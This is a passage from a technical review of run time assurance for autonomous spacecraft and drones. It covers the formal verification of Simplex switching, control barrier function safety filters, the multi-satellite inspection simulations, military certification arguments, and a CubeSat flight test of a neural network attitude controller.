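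Hobbs used the same general methods for the spacecraft collision avoidance requirements, but her Georgia Tech abstract doesn't name a tool or give the number of properties proved or errors found. Lucas Wagner, a co-author of the 2021 conference paper, also helped write JKind and had helped Hobbs learn formal methods for her master's thesis. SpeAR and AGREE are therefore plausible candidates for the later work, but this is an inference. The abstract supports the claim that engineers can write spacecraft RTA requirements formally and analyse them, but an engineer deciding whether to copy the method would also want to know how many mistakes the analysis caught.

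Neither the description of tools in her thesis nor her dissertation abstract connects her team with FRET. The closest link is NASA's Alwyn Goodloe, who sat on her dissertation committee and whom Mavridou lists as a FRET collaborator. FRET is best understood as NASA's comparable tool. The two are technically similar because FRET can export requirements for checking in Lustre, the language that JKind also reads.

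### NASA's proof of the Simplex architecture

Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA Langley later modelled the physics that a linear model checker leaves out. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), they represented a drone as a hybrid program, which combines discrete decisions, such as switching controllers, with continuous motion. They used a theorem prover, in which a person guides the proof and the computer checks each step.

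Let $\alpha$ be the primary controller, $\beta$ the backup controller and $M$ the condition under which the primary controller may keep control. Their model of the Simplex architecture is

$$\big((?M;\; m_{\tau,M}(\alpha)) \,\cup\, (?\lnot M;\; \beta)\big)^{*}.$$

If $M$ is true, the system runs $\alpha$ and checks $M$ again within time $\tau$. If $M$ is false, it runs $\beta$. The star means this can repeat any number of times.

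Slagel and colleagues proved a general rule that reduces proving the whole system safe to three smaller proofs. The engineer chooses a handover condition $H$ describing states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. The engineer then proves that the system starts safe, with $M$ or $H$ true. The second proof is that, from any safe state, the monitored primary controller keeps the system safe and leaves it with $M$ or $H$ true. The third is that the backup controller, starting from any state in $H$, keeps the system safe however long it runs.

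*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, a set of conference slides by Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), applies the rule to an aircraft that starts from rest and flies towards a wall. Suppose it must stop within 16 metres and can speed up or slow down by at most 1 m/s every second. At full acceleration it reaches the halfway point at 4 m/s and needs exactly the remaining 8 metres to stop, as the spacecraft did. A monitor that checked continuously could wait until halfway to switch. If it checks once a second, it has to switch at 4.5 metres, because an aircraft moving at 3 m/s there can reach 8 metres and 4 m/s by the next check. The checks can be at most four seconds apart, because the aircraft can get from rest to halfway in that time.

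The FRETish term "immediately" does not account for this delay. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that it means the same step in the model and does not establish an instant response in the physical robot. In the NASA work on a drone following another drone, Slagel and colleagues could not complete the proof until they limited the time between checks to the range of permitted speeds divided by the braking rate. This limit became a separate requirement, which they had not started with.

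Their proofs treat the primary controller as a black box, so they can be applied to a neural network, but they assume limits on speed or acceleration. In practice, the vehicle's hardware or another mechanism has to enforce those limits. The rule above doesn't specify when control returns to the primary controller. A second version specifies this and adds a proof that the system can recover after $M$ becomes false. The proof shows that at least one possible run returns to a state where $M$ is true, but not that every run does.

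The examples are simple, with motion in one or two dimensions, and Slagel and colleagues do not address the difficulties of putting RTA into an industrial system. Their general model also does not separately treat faults, interlocks or human operators, the three things Hobbs added to the Simplex architecture.

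## Using the requirements to judge an autonomous controller

After a requirement passes a model checker, an engineer must still turn it into a limit on the commands the vehicle accepts, in a form that an onboard computer can calculate several times a second. These limits can also help compare controllers. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing safety mechanisms under the same primary controller by counting the seconds each mechanism spends in control and measuring how far it changes each command. An engineer can also keep the mechanism fixed, swap the controller, and use the same measurements to see which neural network needs the most correction.

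### From a requirement to a limit

The active set invariance filter (ASIF) finds the safe command closest to the primary controller's by solving this problem at each step:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{des} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

Here $U$ is the set of commands the actuators can deliver, and $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Engineers call the inequality a control barrier condition. They call $h$ a control barrier function if some command in $U$ can always satisfy the inequality.

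The function $\alpha$ is increasing and is zero at zero. At the edge, where $h$ is zero, this gives Nagumo's condition that $h$ must not fall. Further inside, $h$ may fall no faster than $\alpha(h)$, so the vehicle must approach more slowly as it nears the edge. Without $\alpha$, the condition would apply only on the edge, and a computer that checks at intervals could let the vehicle cross it between checks.

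For the straight-line spacecraft, take $h = 2d - v^2$ and $\alpha(h) = h$, and let $u$ be its acceleration towards the obstacle, between −1 and 1. The condition becomes

$$-2v(1+u) + 2d - v^2 \ge 0.$$

Suppose the primary controller asks for full acceleration, $u = 1$, at a distance of 8 metres:

| Speed (m/s) | $h$ | Acceleration the filter allows (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 (no change) |
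| 3 | 7 | 1/6 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

A Simplex mechanism would have allowed full acceleration at 3 m/s and then switched to full braking at the edge. The choice of $\alpha$ sets how gradually the filter intervenes. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the filter would not intervene at 3 m/s, but it would have to brake harder later. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means deciding how early is too early to intervene, a question the Auto GCAS developers settled with test pilots.

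The guarantee also requires that a command meeting the condition always exists. In this example one does, because full braking keeps $h$ from falling. Requiring only that distance stay above zero would not work, because with $h = d$ the rate of change is $-v$, which does not depend on $u$, so the filter cannot change it by choosing a different command. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the key challenge of the method.

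### Five spacecraft and a dozen constraints

Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, adapted requirements from Hobbs's dissertation and a related 2021 paper. In their simulations, 12 kg CubeSats called deputies inspect a passive satellite, the chief, in low Earth orbit. They wrote twelve inequalities, which amount to these rules for each deputy:

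- Stay at least 10 metres from the chief and from every other deputy, measured between centres.
- Slow down on approach, to at most 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance from the chief.
- Keep the Sun out of the sensor's 60-degree field of view, both when looking at the chief and if the sensor were to turn towards another deputy.
- Stay within 1,000 metres of the chief.
- Follow a path that would cause no collision if the thrusters failed, checked for the next 500 seconds.
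- Move no faster than 1 m/s along any axis.
- Use no more fuel than a total velocity change of 20 m/s requires.

The separation rule needs the same correction for stopping distance as the rule for the straight-line spacecraft. With the study's values, though, the approach speed limit is stricter than the corrected separation rule for a deputy heading straight at the chief, until about the last 30 centimetres before the 10-metre boundary. The speed limit, which is meant partly to reduce the harm from a fault, therefore provides most of the protection against a collision.

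Dunlap and colleagues point out that the thruster-failure rule guarantees safety for all time only if the check extends forever. The check covers 500 seconds, roughly a twelfth of the approximately 102-minute orbit at this altitude, so a disabled deputy could pass it and still drift into the chief later.

They compared centralised and decentralised control. Under centralised control, one filter handles all the deputies and has access to every command. Under decentralised control, each deputy has its own filter, which receives the other deputies' positions and velocities but not their commands. In one simulation, an aggressive controller drove five deputies towards the chief for 1,000 seconds, then tried to push them out beyond 1,000 metres for another 2,000 seconds. Both arrangements satisfied every constraint that the filters enforced.

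Dunlap and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo test with 2,000 sets of starting positions and speeds for five deputies. They replaced any set that already broke a rule and simulated each one for 500 seconds. The centralised filter succeeded in every run. The decentralised filters succeeded in 90.95% of runs and failed in 181.

All the failures came from the rule about pointing a sensor at another deputy. The formula for that rule assumes a deputy can accelerate at its full rate to stay out of the forbidden zone. A deputy that has to avoid two zones at once may be unable to use its full thrust to avoid either one, and the other deputies receive no information about the conflict. The centralised filter can move another deputy instead. When Dunlap and colleagues removed the rule and repeated the 2,000 runs, the decentralised filters succeeded in all of them. The mission loses little without the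 rule, since the deputies normally point their sensors at the chief. But the failures show that sensible constraints can be impossible to satisfy together, much as two reasonable requirements can fail a realizability check.

The centralised filter's perfect score should also be treated with some caution. The primary controller issued no commands in the Monte Carlo runs, so they tested the filter against orbital drift and awkward starting positions. The hostile controller appeared only in individual simulations. If the 2,000 starts are treated as independent random draws, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 in 670.

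The fuel limit competes with all the other rules, because avoiding a collision uses fuel. Dunlap and colleagues therefore left it out of the filter and handled it with a separate switch. When the predicted fuel use reaches the limit, a backup controller moves the deputy onto an ellipse around the chief. The deputy can coast there and stays clear of the chief, but it may break some of the other rules, such as the one about the Sun.

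### Making the case to a certifier

MIL-HDBK-516C, the U.S. military's airworthiness certification criteria, implicitly assumes that engineers can verify a control function directly against the vehicle. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, including Hobbs, looked for another way to satisfy it when the controller is a neural network backed up by an ASIF. They examined sections 14 and 15 and found two criteria that such a network could not easily meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 calls for an evaluation of how the software could contribute to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify every function of the integrated system.

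For these two criteria they wrote an assurance argument, a tree in which evidence supports small claims and those support a large one. The top claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network issues an unsafe command. It rests on the claims that every command passes through the filter and that the filter's output always satisfies the safety constraints. These rest on evidence that the algorithm finishes in time, that the barrier functions are correct, and that the filter can satisfy all of them together.

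Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence that an engineer who adopts the argument still has to supply (their breakdown by type adds up to 55, including one goal left to the implementer). The largest group is 11 proofs and mathematical analyses. Others include simulation results, expert reviews, tool checks and hazard analysis tables. Engineers who use the filter therefore still have a lot to verify, but most of it is equations, models and simple software, which they know how to check.

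The argument partly satisfies 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that a constraint rules out. For example, it could not have covered jet wash in the Have Leash test, because that filter had no constraint for it. The top claim also assumes that the vehicle carries out each command correctly and that nothing interrupts the filter's control, so it does not cover a jammed control surface or a pilot who takes over.

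The claim that the filter can satisfy all its constraints at once needs particular care, given the 181 failures in the inspection study. The evidence that a safety constraint is the right one consists of a written specification, peer review and an authority's signature. Hobbs's work on requirements would be most useful here, where the case depends most on human judgement. Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse other important sections, including 4 and 6, which concern systems and control behaviour. They also say that domain experts and regulators must vet any such argument. A team with a real aircraft would have to fill in the evidence and then persuade those reviewers.

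### What changed when the team built it

The Air Force Research Laboratory's three-year STARS program combined learned controllers, RTA and an operator interface for spacecraft working close together. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program's safety constraints came from Hobbs's earlier hazard analysis. Her first versions were in past-time linear temporal logic, in which a formula refers only to the present and the past. The intent of the requirements "generally stayed intact", but their formal meaning varied with the type of RTA and the use case. A proof about the original formulas therefore does not automatically apply to the barrier functions. Someone has to show that the new formula implies the old one, or prove the property again.

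The prototype interface also lets operators rank the constraints, change their values and turn them off. This is useful when a mission changes, but a barrier function that works for one set of values may fail for another. In the inspection study, for instance, the speed limits are enforceable only if the thrusters can overcome the natural drift of the orbit in the worst case. The study's thrusters have about ten times the acceleration they need for that. Raising the limits far enough would use up that margin, so the software would have to check again after every change that the thrusters are strong enough.

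STARS also found that networks trained with RTA running can come to depend on it in risky states, unless the training reward includes a penalty for each intervention. An engineer could detect this dependence by counting interventions, but not by counting collisions alone, because the RTA filter prevents them.

Tests on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors suggested that computing power is a smaller obstacle. The networks and most of the RTA configurations took well under 2 milliseconds at their slowest, and a control loop running ten times a second allows 100 milliseconds per step. The filter took longer when the primary controller's command was unsafe, which is also when the filter is most needed, so timing tests should include a controller that issues unsafe commands.

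The team also tried to do without the filter. Working with researchers at Stanford, they proved that a network for docking in two dimensions would always reach the chief from anywhere in a bounded region, and never at an unsafe speed. Hobbs and colleagues call this result state of the art but say it also shows the limits of direct proof, which so far works for systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple motion.

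### A learned controller in orbit

The flight described in the 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues tested attitude control, not collision avoidance. A neural network set the direction a CubeSat should point, and the satellite's ordinary control system turned it. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away. About 1,250 seconds into the test, it failed the 30-degree requirement but still met the 45-degree one. Putting the Sun requirement first is right if sunlight could damage the sensor.

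A separate statistical model, called a watchdog, monitored activity inside the network to predict whether the satellite would meet both requirements. Its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor strayed too far from the target.

The staged ground tests before the flight caught the error in the pointing commands. The tests on the flight processor also showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. The ground tests matched the flight well, with attitude usually within 5 degrees. The team made that comparison after the flight, using its actual starting conditions. The match is good evidence that the models were accurate, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the flight in advance.

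The result transfers only partly to collision avoidance. Attitude has three degrees of freedom instead of six, and a pointing error usually threatens power or communication, a problem easier to manage than a collision. The paper gives no figures for how well a safety filter worked in orbit, because Hobbs and colleagues leave the analysis of RTA performance to later work. They also consider RTA limited to switching or adjusting the requested direction when a network chooses directions, as this one did, instead of forces or torques. Both methods tend to intervene more than necessary.

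### When the model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a proof holds only for its model, sensors and stated requirements. Suppose the straight-line spacecraft's thruster is 10% weaker than the model assumes. When the spacecraft is 8 metres from the obstacle and moving at 4 m/s, the filter correctly commands full braking, but the spacecraft still hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s.

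One way to handle the error is to build it into the safe set. If the engineer knows that braking might be 10% weaker, the safe set becomes $v^2 \le 1.8d$. This prevents that collision and lowers the speed limit at 8 metres only slightly, from 4 m/s to about 3.8. A robust control barrier function generalizes this by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. Even if the range contains infinitely many disturbances, the filter needs to check only the corners when the range has flat sides and corners.

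If a system simulates its recovery in flight, as Auto GCAS does, engineers can replace the single predicted path with a set containing every state the vehicle might reach. The tutorial describes a way to find a box around that set with one simulation of a system that has twice as many state variables. The box usually includes states the vehicle could never reach, so the mechanism may act earlier than necessary and cause false alarms.

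These methods need a limit on the error, and their guarantee no longer holds if the error exceeds it. The tutorial therefore recommends a backup controller for when the filter finds no safe command, and a way to steer the vehicle back if something pushes it outside the safe set. A fault monitor can stop the filter from acting on data from a failed sensor, but the vehicle then loses the filter's protection until the fault clears. STARS researchers have also developed RTA methods for sudden faults and bounded disturbances.

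Staged tests can reveal problems that no margin covers, such as the CubeSat's overly frequent commands, and they show how large the errors really are. For attitude control, the 2026 comparison with flight data is a good start. But the team had not yet injected sensor or actuator faults into its hardware tests, so those tests provide little evidence about the failures that worry critics most.

Run time assurance also adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller is enough or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. For a complex controller flying near another spacecraft, there is a reasonable case for accepting these risks if the team has measured the errors it allows for.
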